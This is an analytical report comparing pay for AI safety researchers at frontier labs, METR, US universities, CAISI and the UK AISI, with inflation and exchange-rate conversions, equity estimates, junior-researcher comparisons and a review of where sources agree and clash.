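| Frontier lab | Anthropic safety researcher (base); OpenAI researcher (total) | $425,000 (2026) | $1,000,000 (2026) |
| US nonprofit | METR technical staff | $240,000 (2024) | $246,000 (2024) |
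| US university | Associate professor of computer science | $188,000 (2025) | – |
| CAISI | Band ZP-V, San Francisco | $191,000 (2026) | – |
| AISI | Level 6, London | $176,000 (2026) | $205,000 (2026) |

The METR base figure may include some bonuses. The two empty cells are for employers that provide pensions and health insurance, but the salary sources don't list their contributions per researcher.

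### The conversions

| Figure | Starting amount | Conversion | Result |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| METR base | $226,800 | × 1.06 | $240,000 |
| METR total | $232,500 | × 1.06 | $246,000 |
| Associate professor | $149,014 | × 11/9 × 1.03 | $188,000 |
| AISI base | £130,000 | × 1.35 | $176,000 |
| AISI total | £130,000 + £21,613 | × 1.35 | $205,000 |

METR's starting amounts are medians calculated from its tax return on ProPublica. The base figure combines pay from METR and its related organisation, and the total adds benefits. Both are then increased by 6%, assuming that American prices rise by 3% a year between 2024 and 2026.

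Adjusting for inflation doesn't turn 2024 pay into 2026 pay. METR advertised a job for an infrastructure engineer this year with a pay midpoint of $357,000, almost 50% above the adjusted figure. That job is senior and isn't research, but METR's pay has probably also risen much faster than prices.

The professor's salary covers nine months, so the conversion adds two months of summer pay at the same monthly rate and adjusts for one year of inflation. The result would be about $153,000 with no summer pay and about $205,000 with three months of it. The salary is also a national median, so a professor at a well-funded department near San Francisco could earn much more.

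The table converts AISI's pay at a market exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, a rounded assumption. Each five-cent change in the rate changes the Level 6 salary by $6,500. The alternative is purchasing-power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. At an assumed parity rate of $1.47 to the pound, AISI's base rises to $191,000, the same as CAISI's, and its total rises to $223,000. Purchasing-power parity is better for comparing living standards, while the market rate is better for comparing what employers spend. Neither adjusts for local costs in London or San Francisco, because parity uses national prices.

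AISI's total includes the employer's pension contribution of £21,613. Epoch AI's lab figure leaves pensions out, so the comparison slightly overstates AISI pay relative to lab pay. Without the pension contribution, the lab total would be 5.7 times AISI pay instead of 4.9 times.

### How many times more labs pay

The next table shows several measures of lab pay as multiples of pay at each of the other employers. The top row compares base salaries. The other rows use total compensation where the first table gives it, and base salary for the university and CAISI.

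| Measure of lab pay | Lab amount | METR | University | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base salary only | $425,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Total compensation | $1,000,000 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Total, with bonus and equity halved | $712,500 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Base plus Anthropic's mean equity expense | $1,233,000 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Base plus a rough median of that expense | $609,000 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
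| Base plus Anthropic's unrecorded share awards, over four years | $1,949,000 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

A lab researcher therefore earns roughly twice as much as the others in base salary, and four to five times as much when equity is included. The university and CAISI ratios in the lower rows are somewhat too high because they leave out those employers' benefits. If benefits were worth 15% of salary, both ratios for total compensation would fall to about 4.6.

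The mean, about $808,000 per employee a year, is annualized from the third-quarter equity expense of $1.07 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The table's median of $184,000 a year is based on the assumption that yearly equity is as unequal as employees' total holdings, where the estimated median is less than a quarter of the mean. This median is probably too low, because total holdings also depend heavily on when someone joined, and two researchers hired in the same month would differ much less. At METR, using a mean instead of a median makes little difference, because the mean total for the six technical staff is only 3% below the median.

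Recorded expense may also understate what Anthropic has promised its staff. On 30 September it had $32.3 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes. Spread evenly over four years and 5,300 employees, that is about $1.5 million each a year, nearly double the third-quarter rate. The $32.3 billion is also based on old share prices. Dividing it by the roughly 1.027 billion units in the final prospectus gives about $31 a unit, compared with a listing price of $83. Halving the equity is a fair test of a fall in share prices, but the estimate could just as easily be too low.

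The choice of nonprofit figure matters about as much as the value of the equity. Using METR's 2026 advertisement instead of its 2024 tax return lowers the ratio of lab to nonprofit base pay from 1.8 to 1.2. With the advertised pay and METR's full 8% pension match, the ratio for total compensation falls from 4.1 to 2.6, a bigger drop than halving the lab's equity causes. The base pay ratio varies even more among other charities. Adjusted for inflation, it is about 3 for FAR.AI's two researchers and 1.2 for Redwood's best-paid technical employee.

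Moving AISI's researcher up or down one level has a smaller effect. The base ratio would be 2.2 at Level 7 and 2.9 at Level 5.

### Is most of the gap equity?

Bonus and equity very probably account for most of the pay gap between the labs and the other four organizations. If total lab pay is $1 million a year and base salary is $425,000, bonus and equity come to $575,000, which is 76% of the gap with METR and 71 to 72% of the gap with each of the other three. They still account for 55 to 62% of the gap if they are worth half as much.

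The claim that equity and bonus make up more than half the gap fails only if they are worth quite little. For the claim to hold, they have to exceed the difference between the lab's base salary and the other employer's pay, which is about $180,000 for METR and $220,000 to $240,000 for the other three. The deliberately low median of $184,000 is just above that difference for METR and below it for the other three.

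Google DeepMind's advertised midpoint for safety research, $213,500, is below METR's adjusted base of $240,000 and only 12% above CAISI's. If DeepMind's researchers earn more than METR's, the difference must come entirely from bonus, equity and benefits.

### Anthropic's average staff cost as a check

Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.28 million a year is 5.4 times the median total for all 11 people in METR's return and 6.5 times the top of the CAISI band. The corresponding ratios for total compensation are lower, at 4.1 and 5.2.

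Neither gap compares equivalent figures. Anthropic's figure is a mean for its whole workforce and includes payroll tax, while METR's is a median for managers and senior staff in 2024. Adjusting the METR figure for inflation alone reduces the gap between them from 5.4 to 5.1. The CAISI figure is a cap on base salary and excludes benefits.

Anthropic's rapid hiring causes an error in the opposite direction, making the published average too low, because that average uses the headcount at the end of the quarter. 杨 reports staff costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 3,700 over those months, and the cost per employee was about $1.7 million a year. That would be 7.2 times the METR median. The check therefore supports a large gap but doesn't show whether the ratio is nearer four or seven.

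### Junior researchers

Junior researchers' pay needs a separate comparison because pay rises with experience at different rates across employers. OpenAI's lowest advertised starting salary for alignment research in June 2026 was $250,000. The table compares it with low-end salaries elsewhere, converted as before.

| Employer | Junior post | Base salary | Lab ratio, junior | Lab ratio, experienced |
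|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US nonprofit | EleutherAI researcher (2024) | $110,000 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| US university | Postdoc (2025) | $68,500 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| CAISI | Bottom of ZP-IV, San Francisco (2026) | $133,000 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AISI | Bottom of Level 3 (2026) | $88,000 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The gap with universities is much wider for juniors, since an associate professor with summer pay earns nearly three times as much as a postdoc. CAISI appears to be an exception only because it has no junior research band, and NIST asks for a record of peer-reviewed publications even for ZP-IV. The nonprofit figure comes from a charity other than METR, so it doesn't show how pay at METR rises with experience.

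There are no figures for junior researchers' equity. If their bonus and equity were the same proportion of base salary as in the experienced researcher's case, a junior lab researcher would receive about $588,000 a year, or 8.6 times a postdoc's salary. However, labs hire few people at this level, so most postdocs do not have such an offer.

### Where the sources agree and clash

Sources agree most closely on base salaries. The salary ranges in the notices for CAISI are almost identical. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist in December 2025, and a job site's copy of NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) gives $121,785 to $197,200 two months later. The 1% difference is the federal pay rise for 2026.

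Visa records and job advertisements also give similar figures for Anthropic. Technical staff in the visa filings from early 2025 had an average salary of about $387,500, and the midpoint of advertised pay for safety research in August 2026 was 10% higher. Fortune (2026) reported a lower range that month, $320,000 to $405,000, because it covered staff software engineers rather than safety researchers.

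Anthropic's London salaries give a slightly lower ratio of lab pay to AISI pay than the tables do. In February 2026 the midpoint of its London range for alignment research was £260,000, twice AISI's Level 6 salary. The ratio based on American lab pay is 2.4 at the market exchange rate and 2.2 at purchasing-power parity. Most of the difference arises because Anthropic advertises lower salaries in London than in San Francisco. The London ratio of 2.0 is the better estimate for someone choosing between the two employers there, and it doesn't depend on an exchange rate.

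Estimates of total pay at labs range from Epoch AI's $1 million to an average of $1.7 million at Anthropic over nine months. The two figures cover different companies and people, and Anthropic's is a mean. Some figures in press reports are far higher. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion, and who left in September after a year. That package went to one exceptional person and probably included several years of shares, many of which someone leaving so early would normally forfeit.

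The payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues differs most from the figures here. Its averages for 2011 to 2021 imply that industry paid AI researchers about 1.7 times as much as universities did, compared with 5.3 times here once equity is included. The gap is partly because the study's data stop in 2021 and partly because they cover far more than labs and associate professors. At the 99th percentile, the study's ratio is almost five. Labs hire from near the top of the field, so the study's figures for top earners are probably closer to what labs pay now than its averages are.

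The 63% gain for academics who moved to industry is lower again, but it is measured against academics who changed universities. An associate professor on $188,000 who took a lab job at $425,000 would gain 126% in base salary alone, though few people in the payroll study had an offer like that.
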